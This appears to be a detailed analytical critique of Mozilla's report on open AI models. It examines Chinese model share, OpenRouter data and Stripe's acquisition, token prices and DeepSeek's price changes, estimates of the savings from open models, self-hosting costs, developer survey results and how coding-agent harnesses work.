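The first row is from *The ATOM Report*. The second is from The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, which describes a preprint that groups models uploaded by individual users separately, with 13.9% of downloads. The third is from Hugging Face's spring review (2026), as reported in daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*. In August, Stan (2026) still gave the Chinese share as 41% in *Hugging Face CEO*, probably repeating the spring figure.

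Chinese models have a much larger lead in measures of recent activity. They were the basis for 70% of new derivatives in February 2026 and accounted for 72.7% of tokens among OpenRouter's leading open models in January. A cumulative count changes slowly because it still includes the years when Llama was the default choice.

None of these measures compares Chinese open models with American closed ones. That comparison requires router data, and the result depends on the router, the month and whether usage is counted in tokens or dollars. There is good evidence that Chinese models lead among open models, but not that the world now uses more Chinese AI than American AI, because most American AI use falls outside all of these sources.

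### Stripe's purchase of OpenRouter

Much of this evidence now depends on OpenRouter, which Stripe is buying. Dina (2026), in *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+*, wrote on 19 August that Stripe had confirmed the deal without disclosing a price. Press reports put the price at figures from $7.5 billion to more than $8 billion. Months earlier, investors had reportedly valued OpenRouter at $1.3 billion, according to Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026).

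OpenRouter promised to keep treating all models equally and to "provide open signals" about how people use them. It said it would not bend this commitment to "any model, any provider, or any parent company". The promise seems to cover the public rankings, but researchers have also relied on data OpenRouter shares privately for work such as *The ATOM Report*. A new owner could stop sharing that data without breaking any public commitment.

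The data could also change for reasons unrelated to secrecy. OpenRouter expects to gain access to Stripe's large customer network. If many established companies join, closed models might gain share even if no existing user switches back to them. Better fraud detection, which OpenRouter also hopes for, might remove some traffic from the totals. Anyone comparing 2027 with 2026 would need to know how much of a shift came from new customers.

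OpenRouter may also have a conflict of interest over routing. Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* estimates that OpenRouter takes a cut of roughly 5%. It therefore earns far more from a token sent to an expensive closed model than from one sent to DeepSeek. OpenRouter says it will route requests solely in the user's interest. If it steered traffic towards costlier models, its rankings would partly reflect its own choices rather than developers'.

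## Prices, revenue and estimated savings

Open models usually cost less per token than closed ones, but Mozilla's figures for revenue and savings come from the summer of 2025, when open models handled only about a fifth of OpenRouter's tokens. The fiftyfold fall in prices is for models that match the best quality available in 2023. Both sets of figures are for rented models, and the costs are considerably different for users who own the hardware.

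### The fiftyfold fall

According to Shrivastava, the first edition put the price of output about as good as that of OpenAI's GPT-4 at $20 per million tokens three years ago and $0.40 in mid-2026. Mozilla looks for the cheapest model that reaches GPT-4's standard at each date, so the model, its developer and the hardware can all change. It uses a blended price, which combines the separate charges for input and output tokens.

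The price of the best model fell by far less than fiftyfold. GPT-4 launched in early 2023 at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, according to Dubach in *AI Models Are the New Rebar*. In August 2026, Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, according to Rai (2026) in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*.

A company's bill can also rise while token prices fall. At $20 per million tokens, a chatbot question that used 1,000 tokens cost 2 cents. The coding agent's bug fix from the section on OpenRouter used about 1.6 million tokens, which cost 64 cents at $0.40 per million. A company that moved from such questions to such bug fixes would therefore pay 32 times as much per task, even though each token cost a fiftieth as much.

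The $20 starting price is hard to trace. It is too low to be GPT-4's launch price, which was $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. NeuronFeed reported that an interim edition started from $45, the average of those two prices, and found a 112-fold fall to the same $0.40. In September 2026, Mozilla put the fall at about 60-fold in 45 months, which dates the starting price to December 2022, three months before GPT-4 came out. The chart may start with text-davinci-003, a weaker model that OpenAI released in late November 2022 at $20 per million tokens. If so, Mozilla's figure understates the fall in the price of GPT-4-level output.

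The end price of $0.40 also looks high. Before DeepSeek raised its prices in August, Goldman Sachs estimated a blended price of about 12 cents for V4 Flash, a much stronger model than GPT-4, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Warns of 'Significant' Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals*. Dubach cites Epoch AI research that found prices falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Mozilla's claim of a fiftyfold fall in three years is cautious by comparison, since it works out to about 3.7-fold a year.

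### How much open releases contributed

Mozilla credits much of the fall to open models, especially Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's releases, which pushed prices down within a few months in 2024. Competition between hosts makes this plausible. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found 16 companies selling access to DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5. Five services sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price. Among open models, those with more hosts tended to be cheaper, though the correlation was weak (−0.23).

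Competition pushes the price of an open model towards the cost of running it. But better chips, smaller models and more efficient software have lowered that cost for closed models too. Nagle and Yue estimated what would happen if open models disappeared and their users moved to the cheapest closed models of equal or better quality. Total spending on OpenRouter would rise by only 1.0% to 3.5%, because companies such as Google also sell small, cheap closed models. The estimate assumes that Google would not raise its prices once the open models were gone, which is doubtful. Open releases probably sped up the fall in prices, but there is no good evidence that they caused most of it.

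### DeepSeek's price rise

Mozilla's September chart shows the first rise in an open model's list price. DeepSeek (2026) introduced new rates on 16 August, with a 50% discount outside peak hours. The table shows the change for V4-Pro, its flagship model, in dollars per million tokens. The old prices are from Devtake and the new ones are from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*.

| Type of token | Before | Off-peak | Peak |
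|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated input (cache reads) | 0.0036 | 0.022 | 0.044 |
| New input | 0.435 | 0.66 | 1.32 |
| Output | 0.87 | 1.98 | 3.96 |

Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) put the rise at up to 1,100%, but that figure applies only to repeated input at peak times, and repeated input is the cheapest kind of token. The bug fix uses about 1.52 million repeated input tokens, 59,000 new ones and 16,000 output tokens. Its cost on V4-Pro rose from 4.5 cents to 10 cents off-peak and 21 cents at peak. Peak hours are weekdays from 9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing, so American companies working normal office hours pay the off-peak rate.

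The increase partly reversed an earlier discount. DeepSeek first listed V4-Pro's output at $3.48, then cut the price by three quarters in a promotion and made the cut permanent in May. August's peak price was 14% above the original price, and the off-peak price was 43% below it. DeepSeek told customers it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably", and Yicai Global reported that demand for computing was outpacing supply.

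V4-Pro's higher prices lasted four weeks. DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1 Flash on 10 September, and from 14 September it sent all V4-Pro requests to the new model and charged that model's rates. Output cost $0.60 per million tokens off-peak and $1.20 at peak, according to Franzen's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (2026). Off-peak V4-Pro customers paid less for output than before the rise, though for a different model. Customers of the older V4 Flash still paid at least twice their former $0.28. Mozilla published its chart on 15 September with a note that mentioned the rise but not the reversal.

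Open weights also let customers avoid the price rise. DeepSeek retired V4 Flash from its own service in September, but other hosts kept selling it. On 26 November it cost 6 cents per million input tokens and 18 cents per million output tokens on OpenRouter, according to Overfeed's *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026). That was less than a third of DeepSeek's off-peak price in August, though the input price had ranged from 4.3 to 10 cents over the previous ten days.

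The host with the lowest list price isn't always the cheapest. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026), from the price tracker ModelIndex, lists 31 hosts for that model. One host, InferenceNet, charged 4.5 cents for new input and 30 cents for output, while DeepSeek charged 15 and 60 cents off-peak. But InferenceNet charged five times as much as DeepSeek for repeated input, so the bug fix would cost 3.0 cents with InferenceNet and 2.3 cents with DeepSeek.

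### From a sixfold price gap to $24.8 billion

Mozilla's estimate of the yearly savings from open models comes from a paper by Frank Nagle (MIT and the Linux Foundation) and Daniel Yue (Georgia Tech). Carey attributes the sixfold price gap to a Linux Foundation analysis and the savings to a Nagle-Yue study, but both figures appear in that paper, so they are probably not independent.

The two economists collected OpenRouter's daily token counts and prices for each model from May to September 2025. They added scores from GPQA (PhD-level science questions), MMLU Pro (knowledge of 14 fields), LiveCodeBench (programming-competition problems) and Chatbot Arena. When prices were weighted by use, open models cost 15.66% as much as closed ones. The paper also gives average prices per million tokens of $0.23 for open models and $1.86 for closed ones, an eightfold gap.

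Shrivastava and Carey both describe the sixfold gap as the difference per request or call at comparable quality. Nagle and Yue measured prices per token, averaged over the models people used. The open models scored about 90% as high as the closed ones on GPQA, so part of the gap reflects weaker models.

Open models' discount was much smaller at the top of the market in 2026. Mozilla's September edition puts the best open model at 60% of the leading closed model's price and 30% of Fable 5's. Tunguz found in July that the median open frontier model was only about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while DeepSeek V4 Flash was roughly 90% cheaper.

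To estimate the savings, Nagle and Yue matched models by quality:

1. For each week from June to August 2025, they looked for open models that beat a given closed model on one of the four tests and also cost less.
2. If they found any, they moved all of the closed model's tokens to one of them. They tried three rules: choose the best performer, the cheapest, or the best value for money.
3. They repeated this for each test and compared the new total spending with the actual total.

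On average, a better and cheaper open model was available for 79.4% of the tokens processed by closed models. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored 0.75 on GPQA, compared with 0.67 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and cost $0.18 per million tokens instead of $2.00. The paper estimates the reduction in spending at 57.4% to 80.0%, with a median of 70.6%.

The last step applies that median to the whole market. The investment firm Menlo Ventures had estimated spending on model access at $3.5 billion in 2024 and $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. Nagle and Yue assumed exponential growth, with spending at a yearly rate of

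*f*(*t*) = 0.896 × e^(2.304*t*) billion dollars,

where *t* is the number of years since the start of 2024. This curve reproduces both of Menlo's totals and gives $26.7 billion for the second half of 2025, or $35.1 billion for the year. Multiplying by 70.6% gives $24.8 billion.

About three quarters of the assumed market is a projection for six months that Menlo had not surveyed. The paper includes two other curves that fit the same data, and two market estimates from other sources. The savings below for those two curves are calculated with the same 70.6% figure.

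| Basis for the 2025 market | Market, $ billion | Saving, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Menlo, straight-line growth | 21.2 | 15.0 |
| Menlo, power-law growth | 24.9 | 17.6 |
| Menlo, exponential growth | 35.1 | 24.8 |
| Google's token counts | 42.7 | 30.2 |
| OpenAI's estimated revenue from its interface | 60.4 | 42.6 |

### Equal quality and switching costs

The savings are real only if the open models were good enough for the work. Nagle and Yue matched models on one test at a time, so a replacement could do better than the original model on science questions but worse on programming. They acknowledge that tests may not measure safety, style and reliability.

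This matters most for Anthropic, which took in $2.70 million of the roughly $4.3 million that the ten largest developers earned on OpenRouter in the week of 14 September 2025. Programming was a fast-growing use of the platform that year, yet none of the four tests measures long agent tasks or changes to existing software. Much of the estimated saving therefore depends on tests that measure little of what many customers were paying for.

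Nagle and Yue also found that open models received 63% to 88% fewer tokens than closed models with similar prices and scores. They suggest that some buyers don't know about the alternatives, or wrongly believe that using an open model exposes their data. They expect the wider market to underuse open models even more than OpenRouter's users do. But OpenRouter's users can switch easily, so those who kept paying more may well have seen differences that the tests didn't measure. The later rise in open models' share doesn't show which explanation is right, because the open models of 2026 were also much better at agent work.

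Switching costs reduce the savings further, and the $24.8 billion estimate excludes them. Suppose rewriting prompts and retesting a product costs $30,000. A company that spends $10,000 a month on closed models would save $7,060 a month and recover that cost in just over four months. A company that spends $500 a month would need about seven years, and it would have changed models for other reasons before then.

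The estimate also assumes that prices would stay the same if most of the market moved to open models. Closed-model companies would probably cut their prices to keep customers, and hosts short of computing power might raise theirs, as DeepSeek did. Nagle and Yue add that some customers could save by moving to newer, cheaper closed models. Their figure is best read as a rough measure of how much extra people paid for closed models in 2025, for whatever reason, not as a forecast of what businesses could save now.

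### A third of use and 4% of revenue

In July, Mozilla announced that open models accounted for a third of AI use but received only 4% of the revenue, and concluded that the value "just isn't flowing back into the open ecosystem". The two figures come from different periods. Nagle and Yue found a 4.18% revenue share from May to September 2025, when open models had 20.67% of OpenRouter's tokens. The one-third share dates from late 2025.

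Low prices alone explain the 4%. If open models have a share *s* of tokens and cost *r* times as much as closed ones, their share of revenue is

*sr* / (*sr* + 1 − *s*).

With a token share (*s*) of 0.2067 and a price relative to closed models (*r*) of 0.1566, open models would have 3.9% of revenue, close to the 4.18% in the study. With a third of tokens at the same relative price, they would have 7.3%. For Mozilla's figures for token share and revenue share to both be true, open models would have to cost a twelfth as much as closed ones. By August 2026, open models' share of spending on Vercel's gateway had reached 14%.

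The 4% also doesn't measure how much money reaches the developers of open models. Nagle and Yue calculated revenue by multiplying each model's tokens by the lowest price any host charged. When an independent host serves DeepSeek's model, the customer pays the host, and DeepSeek may get nothing, so the developers' share could be well below 4%. Some developers also earn money from closed models, subscriptions or other businesses.

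Mozilla presents the savings from open models as a benefit to users and the models' low revenue as a problem for the ecosystem, but low prices cause both. If developers charged more to fund their work, users would save less.

### What self-hosting costs

A company that runs a model itself pays for hardware and staff instead of tokens. For Kimi K3, the hardware alone is expensive. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of the free serving program vLLM, recommends eight Nvidia B300 or eight AMD MI355X graphics processors (GPUs). Lambda, a cloud company, used 16 GPUs across two servers. Yotta Labs (2026) warns that eight GPUs with 192 gigabytes each can barely hold K3's weights, leaving almost no memory for processing requests. NeuronFeed's summary of the interim edition gives a minimum of 64 GPUs.

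The requirements depend on the GPUs' memory and the number of users. According to a user-written guide on Hugging Face, a product with heavy traffic quickly needs several servers. K3, which is three points behind the leader, fits on one server with the newest GPUs, so the ten-point loss that Mozilla's chart shows for single servers seems to apply to older or smaller servers.

Spheron (2026), which rents out GPUs, offered eight B300s for $53.92 an hour on 12 November. This was a spot price, so the machines may not stay available. At that rate, the server would cost about $39,000 over a 30-day month. An engineer at an assumed $15,000 a month would bring the total to about $54,000. A company that spends less than that each month on renting K3 would lose money by hosting it.

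Idle time makes the server a worse deal. If staff use it for only 40 of the 168 hours in a week, each useful hour costs $226. Customers who pay by the token avoid this problem, because a hosting company can fill one customer's quiet hours with another's requests. At 30% of Fable 5's price, K3's output costs about $15 per million tokens from a host. Counting only output, the server would have to produce about 1,000 tokens a second, day and night, to be worth $39,000 a month.

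A company may also run the same model less efficiently than a specialist host does. Pipeshift's *How to Use and Deploy Kimi K3* notes that Moonshot reports reusing stored text for more than 90% of input on coding work, but a new installation won't necessarily match that. In Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user describes getting K3 to run on older Nvidia GPUs. A memory bug stopped one serving program from loading the model, so the user had to switch to another. List prices don't include the skilled staff time this kind of work takes.

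Yotta Labs recommends renting K3 and self-hosting smaller models for high-volume work. This is sensible for companies mainly concerned with cost, though others may pay extra to keep sensitive data on their own machines. In Mozilla's survey, the most common difficulty developers named was infrastructure or computing costs, at 27%.

### Stripe's 73% saving

In an account of the first edition, Carey cites Stripe as an example of the savings from switching. The company reportedly cut its costs by 73% and needed only a third as many GPUs after moving to open models running on vLLM.

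Introl, a company that sells GPU infrastructure services, makes the claim in its blog post *vLLM Production Deployment*, but describes Stripe as moving to vLLM from Hugging Face Transformers, another program for running models. In this account, Stripe was already running models on its own GPUs, so the saving came from better serving software, not from replacing a closed model. The post's only source is an "internal case study" from 2024, with no link or published document.

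A large saving from such a change is plausible. Older programs reserve memory for the longest possible answer, so a 100-token reply may occupy space for 4,096 tokens. vLLM assigns memory in small blocks as the answer grows, which lets one GPU handle more requests at once. But if each GPU cost the same, using a third of the GPUs would cut hardware costs by 67%, so the other six percentage points need a separate explanation.

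Sully.ai, a company that automates medical notes, is a better example of a switch from closed to open models. NVIDIA's *Leading Inference Providers Achieve Lowest Token Cost With Open Source Models* reports that the switch cut Sully.ai's costs by 90% and made important tasks 65% faster. NVIDIA sells the chips involved, so it had an incentive to choose a flattering case. Sully.ai also made the saving by using a hosting company, rather than by running the models itself.

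## The developer survey: wide use, less deployment

More developers use open models than closed ones, but open-model users are less likely to have them in production, meaning in a live product or business process. In the survey SlashData ran with Mozilla in May 2026, 51% of open-model users had them in production, compared with 63% of closed-model users. The difference is too large to be due to chance. Mozilla attributes the gap to a lack of tooling, which is plausible, but several other explanations fit the answers about as well.

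### Who answered

SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* describes the respondents as 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to their applications. Mozilla's July announcement shortened this to "developers", a much larger group. A programmer who only uses an AI assistant to write software without AI features would presumably not have been counted.

According to SlashData's *Methodology*, the company usually recruits respondents through commercial panels, its own panel and Developer Nation, a community that includes forum users, newsletter readers and podcast listeners. These respondents chose to sign up, so they are not a random sample of the world's developers and may be keener than average to try new models. SlashData removes bots and people who answer too quickly or contradict themselves, for example by claiming to use a JavaScript framework but not to know JavaScript.

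SlashData also weights some surveys. If South Asia supplies too many respondents, for example, each South Asian answer counts for less. Mozilla's regional table lists weighted sample sizes, so SlashData evidently weighted this one. Weighting can correct the mix of regions, but not differences in enthusiasm that SlashData didn't measure.

Four sample sizes are in circulation, and they belong to different questions.

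| Sample size | Who it covers | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1,494 | Developers adding AI to their applications | Use of open and closed models, overall production rates |
| 1,410 or 1,411 | Probably current and former users of open models | Difficulties with open models, comparison of those who stayed with those who left |
| 954 | Professional developers | Production rates by company size |
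| "950+" | Presumably the same 954 | Mozilla's July announcement |

The announcement gave the smallest respondent count, 954 professionals, alongside findings from the full sample. The 51% production rate can't come from those professionals alone, because their rate was at least 53% at every company size.

The second row is an inference. About 1,180 respondents (79% of 1,494) used open models, so a base of 1,411 must include about 230 who did not. They are probably former users, because Mozilla's chart compares developers "still using open" with those who "churned away".

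### Who uses which models

SlashData found that 79% of respondents used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones.

Those three groups add up to 100%, so, allowing for rounding, at most 1.5% of the developers counted use neither. But some developers add AI to an application with a small model they trained themselves, for example to detect fraud, and they might well have answered "neither". SlashData may have left them out of the base or given them no such option. In either case, the 79% would be a share of developers who use at least one of the two kinds of model. If one in ten of all developers adding AI used neither, the share using open models would be 71%.

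Tunguz, in *What 375 AI Builders Actually Ship*, reports broadly similar results from a venture investor's smaller survey, in which 22% of teams used only open models and 11% used only closed ones. The total share using open models is unclear, because Tunguz gives it as both 70% and 350 of 413 teams, which is 85%. The 70% is probably the share using mostly or only open models.

Developers used open models for an average of 5.1 purposes, compared with 4.6 for closed models. Among those who chose open models, 30% gave lower cost as a reason and 28% gave privacy, according to Shrivastava. Mozilla's announcement also called cost and privacy the top reasons, but it quotes SlashData's Álvaro Ruiz Cubero as saying that 31% of buyers prioritise licensing terms. That would put licensing above cost, so the 31% must come from a different question or a different group of respondents.

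Open models were most popular in Greater China and the rest of East Asia, where 89% of respondents used them. The figure for Western Europe was 70%, according to Carey. Based on the regional sample sizes, the margin of error is about four points for Greater China and five for the other two regions, so the gap is much larger than chance would explain. Closed models were more widely used than open ones only in Western Europe and South America. Mozilla warns that its samples for Oceania (39 people) and for Eastern Europe and the former Soviet states (98) are too small to be reliable.

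Mozilla's announcement links the 89% to governments "treating open source as a cornerstone of national strategy", which a survey of developers can't show. Chinese developers also have less choice, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't officially offer their models in mainland China.

Shrivastava gives another 89% figure, this one for the share of firms that use at least one open-source AI component. It probably comes from a different study, since SlashData surveyed developers rather than firms, and the match with the Asian figure looks like a coincidence.

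### The production gap

The 12-point gap is between people who already use open models and people who already use closed ones. It is much smaller among all respondents because more of them use open models. About 40% of all respondents had an open model in production (51% of the 79% who use one), and about 45% had a closed model in production (63% of the 71% who use one).

SlashData describes a funnel in which open models drop out between first use and production. The rates for pilots were closer, at 60% for open models and 65% for closed ones. But the 60% with open models in pilots and the 51% with them in production add up to more than 100%, so some developers must have had them in both, presumably in different projects. The survey therefore doesn't show what share of pilots reached production.

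For a random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin of error on a share *p* is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With about 1,180 users of open models and 1,060 users of closed ones, the margin of error is 2.9 points for each production rate. If the two groups were separate, the margin on the difference would be about 4 points, which would put the gap between 8 and 16 points. But about 750 people belong to both groups, and developers who get one kind of model into production are probably more likely to do so with the other, which would narrow the margin. Weighting widens it. Neither effect is likely to eliminate the gap, but the formula doesn't account for bias in who signed up.

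The overlap between users of open and closed models matters more for explaining the gap. Suppose developers who use both had a 60% production rate for each. The overall rates of 51% for open models and 63% for closed ones would then require a rate of about 35% among developers who use only open models and 70% among those who use only closed ones. The whole gap would come from differences between these two groups, and open models would be no harder to deploy for developers who had tried both. The most useful comparison is therefore within the half of the sample that uses both.

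Open models trail closed ones in production use mainly at large companies. At businesses with 2 to 50 employees, 53% of professional developers who used open models had them in production, compared with 54% of those who used closed models. At companies with more than 1,000 employees, the rates were 57% and 73%. The 73% is a share of developers who used closed models, but Shrivastava describes it as the share of large enterprises that "have adopted closed AI".

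The gap at small businesses is one point. The problem seems to be concentrated in larger organisations, so it is a mistake to read the headline as a warning to startups.

### Tooling as the explanation

SlashData and Mozilla argue that open models lack the tools and services to run them, such as hosting, upgrade paths and the harness around the model. They point out that few developers complain about performance, and argue that large companies would do much better with open models if money or in-house expertise were the obstacle.

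Mozilla's table of difficulties covers eight regions. The six with reliable samples are below.

| Difficulty with open models | All | W. Europe and Israel | North America | Greater China | South Asia | Rest of East Asia | South America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure or compute costs | 27% | 25% | 26% | 29% | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% | 20% | 27% | 18% | 39% | 29% | 28% |
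| Maintenance and updates | 24% | 27% | 26% | 18% | 26% | 20% | 31% |
| Deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% | 27% | 24% | 19% | 24% | 11% | 30% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% | 17% | 16% | 21% | 31% | 24% | 23% |
| Performance not good enough | 17% | 18% | 15% | 13% | 22% | 16% | 17% |
| No major challenges | 12% | 9% | 21% | 16% | 5% | 14% | 4% |
| Weighted sample size | 1,411 | 286 | 277 | 206 | 192 | 164 | 147 |

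Performance tied for last with poor documentation. But evaluating models, fine-tuning them and integrating them into existing systems each got 18%, so performance also tied with several of the operational problems that Mozilla emphasises. The list had one option for performance and nine for everything else. If SlashData had asked separately about reasoning, accuracy and long documents, more people would probably have picked at least one of those than picked performance.

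Compute cost, the most common complaint, is only partly a tooling problem. Better software can serve more requests on the same hardware, but someone still has to pay for the hardware. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues more generally that open-weight models "often remain inert for most users" because a large model needs continuous access to GPUs and people to manage them, while ordinary software can run on widely available processors. A direct test of Mozilla's theory would compare the production rates of developers who rent an open model with those of developers who run one themselves.

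Mozilla headed the table "Every region names the same blockers". The same problems come up everywhere, but their order varies a lot, so one tooling programme would not suit every region equally well. Cost ranks first in only one of the six regions, Greater China. Security concerns lead by a wide margin in South Asia, at 39%. Only 11% of respondents in East Asia outside Greater China have trouble with deployment, compared with 30% in South America.

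A bigger weakness is that the table covers only open models. Explaining why they reach production less often would require knowing how often users of closed models report the same difficulties. If 26% of closed-model users also worry about security, those worries can't account for much of the gap.

The argument from company size is stronger, but it rests on small groups. If a third of the 954 professionals worked at small businesses and another third at large enterprises, each group would have about 250 users of open models. The rise from 53% to 57% would then have a margin of error of almost nine points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about thirteen. The 19-point rise for closed models is clearly real, so open models probably do benefit less from company size, but the sample is too small to rule out some benefit.

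Even a perfectly flat line could have causes other than tooling. Large companies need audits, contracts and support when a system fails. Mozilla notes that closed models come with these "packaged by default", including SOC 2 (a security audit standard), compliance with HIPAA (the US health-privacy law) and a promise not to keep customers' data. An established supplier could sell the same assurances for an open model without any new tools. Large companies may also give their models harder work. Closed models are still clearly ahead in professional knowledge work and long documents, which matter more to a bank than to a five-person startup.

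SlashData's respondents answered in May, before Kimi K3 nearly closed the gap on Terminal-Bench, so capability was also a more likely obstacle then than it would have been in the autumn.

Some of the gap may come from people who never meant to deploy anything. Stack Overflow (2025), which surveyed more than 1,000 developers and technologists that March, concluded that trust and learning were central to younger developers' use of open-source AI. SlashData's figures give this some support. About 540 of its 1,494 respondents were not among the 954 professionals. If they used open models about as often as the professionals did, between 40% and 47% of the open-model users among them had one in production, a lower share than at companies of any size. These respondents can't explain the 16-point gap at large enterprises, though, because that comparison covers only professionals.

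Timing could also explain the lower deployment rate. Open models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway more than doubled between April and June. If many of SlashData's respondents also started using open models that spring, they had little time to deploy them in production by May. Repeating the survey in 2027 would show whether deployment catches up.

Tooling probably explains part of the gap, since maintenance, deployment and support are all common complaints. But the survey can't show how much, so Mozilla's summary, "tooling, not capability", is more definite than the evidence allows.

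### Why people stopped using open models

For each difficulty, Mozilla's chart of former users shows the share of former users who report it minus the share of current users who do. If 30% of former users and 20% of current users reported maintenance, the result would be +10. A difficulty scores zero if both groups report it at the same rate, however common it is.

By this measure, former users were no more likely to report problems with cost or compliance, but they were more likely to report operational problems. Carey identifies these as integration, maintenance and operational complexity, "not performance". This is better evidence for Mozilla's theory than the table of difficulties. Compute cost may be the most common complaint, but people who complain about it seem no more likely to give up.

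However, IT之家 lists performance, integration and maintenance among the operational problems that keep open models out of production. The Chinese word it uses for performance, 性能, can also refer to speed, so the two accounts may not conflict. Unlike wrong answers, slow responses would fit Mozilla's explanation, because speed depends partly on how a model is hosted.

The "Why teams churn" chart has a base of 1,410, almost identical to the 1,411 for the table of difficulties, so SlashData probably asked everyone the same question and split the answers afterwards. If so, the chart shows what former users found difficult, which is not necessarily why they left. Differences of less than about six points could also easily be chance if there were only about 230 former users.

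### The borrowed success rates

The first edition of Mozilla's report cited figures from another study to support its explanation. According to Shrivastava, AI projects reach production 67% of the time with help from an established vendor and 33% of the time when a company builds them alone. Only 5% of pilots bring a measurable financial benefit.

All three numbers appear in *The GenAI Divide*, which Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) wrote for Project NANDA, an MIT project on connecting AI agents. They reviewed more than 300 public AI initiatives, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. They didn't compare open and closed models. The 67% and 33% are for buying and building, and a vendor may well build its product on an open model, while an in-house team may use a closed one through an API. The two figures are therefore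 weak evidence about why open models lag.

These figures may not even be success rates. In the text, Challapally and colleagues write that external partnerships "reached deployment ~67% of the time". But a table lists nearly the same numbers, 66% and 33%, under the heading "% of Deployments", and they add up to almost 100%, as they would if they were shares of all successful projects. The researchers also admit that they lack precise data on how many projects companies started, which is needed to calculate a success rate.

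Challapally and colleagues warn that the difference may come from the organisations rather than the approach, since companies that choose partners may differ in skill and appetite for risk. The figures changed again in Fortune (2025), which reported that internal builds succeed "only one-third as often" as purchased tools. That would put the success rate of internal builds at about 22%, but in the original they succeed about half as often.

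The 5% figure has worse problems. It covers AI tools made for a specific task, which 60% of organisations had investigated, 20% had piloted and 5% had successfully put to use. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who went through the study in detail, points out that the 5% is a share of all the organisations, most of which never ran a pilot. Among those that did, a quarter succeeded. That 25% also conflicts with the other figures, because success rates of 67% and 33% can't average 25%, whatever the mix of projects. The researchers must have used different standards of success in different places.

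To count as a success in the 5% figure, a tool had to have a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, so a useful tool that only broke even would count as a failure. The trade site BigDATAwire made a similar complaint, and also criticised the researchers for not explaining how they calculated the figure. Wiblin thinks it comes from the 52 interviews alone, which would mean it represents two or three organisations. With three successes out of 52, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 16%.

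Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, called the study "propagandized clickbait". Wiblin objects more specifically that the study's writers were developing or selling the kind of agent technology they recommended. Their figures may still be right, but outsiders have too little published data to check them.

Another problem with Mozilla's use of the study is that its conclusions contradict Mozilla's. Challapally and colleagues state that the main barrier "is not infrastructure, regulation, or talent" but the inability of most AI systems to learn from feedback. Their respondents ranked the quality of models' output as the second most frequent barrier, after unwillingness to adopt new tools. Large companies were the worst at turning pilots into wider use, whereas SlashData found that production rates for closed models rise with company size.

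### The 2025 survey

McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI* presents an earlier survey of more than 700 technology leaders and senior developers in 41 countries, which the firm conducted with the Mozilla Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The answers describe the market around January 2025, when Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma were the most common open tools in businesses.

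At that time, 63% of respondents said that their organisation used an open model, rising to 72% in the technology industry. The 79% in 2026 does not show growth from this 63%, because the earlier figure is for organisations and the later one is for developers who were already adding AI to an application. Those developers would have had a higher rate even if use had not changed.

The figures on security are also hard to compare. In 2025, 62% of respondents were concerned about cybersecurity and 54% about regulatory compliance. In 2026, 26% chose a single option covering security, privacy and compliance as one of their difficulties. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that concern fell, because people can be concerned about a risk without counting it among their difficulties.

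In the earlier survey, respondents compared open and proprietary tools directly, which the 2026 table of difficulties doesn't show. Sixty percent said open tools were cheaper to implement and 46% said they were cheaper to maintain, but 48% said proprietary tools delivered value faster. The complaint that open tools take longer to deliver value was therefore already common more than a year before SlashData measured the production gap. Most users of open models were still satisfied, most often citing performance and ease of use. By 2026, maintenance and deployment were among the most common difficulties, perhaps because more developers had moved from trying open models to running them.

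## The software around the model

Mozilla considers the harness the most important of the missing tools. It said in July that changing the harness can affect performance more than switching models. Its main example is a gap of almost 22 points between two harnesses, but faulty test tasks probably account for part of it. The evidence is better for Mozilla's other claim, that whoever controls the harness controls how AI behaves.

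### One task, step by step

A language model can only turn text into more text, so the software around it, called the harness, opens files and runs programs for it. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a wrong date on a company's invoices. The permission rules below are those of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in manual mode, as described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

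1. The harness puts together the first prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of tools the model may call, any saved notes about the project, and the developer's request. The model knows nothing else about the project.
2. The model replies with a request to search the code for the date function. A search can't change anything, so the harness runs it without asking and adds the result to the next prompt.
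3. The model proposes a change to one file. The harness shows it to the developer and waits for approval.
4. The model requests a run of the project's tests. This means running a command on the developer's computer, so the harness asks again. The developer can tell it to stop asking about such commands.
5. The tests pass, and the model requests an upload of the fix to the copy of the code that the whole team uses. The developer sees a third prompt much like the other two, although a mistake would now affect colleagues.

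The harness also manages memory. When a task involves more text than the model can take in at once, the harness has to drop or summarise earlier steps. Anything the agent will need in a later session has to go into a file or database that the harness can reload.

Other kinds of agents work the same way. In a web browser, for example, the harness turns the model's decisions into clicks and keystrokes and can limit which sites the agent visits, according to Modular's *Agent harnesses*.

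### Why Mozilla cares who controls it

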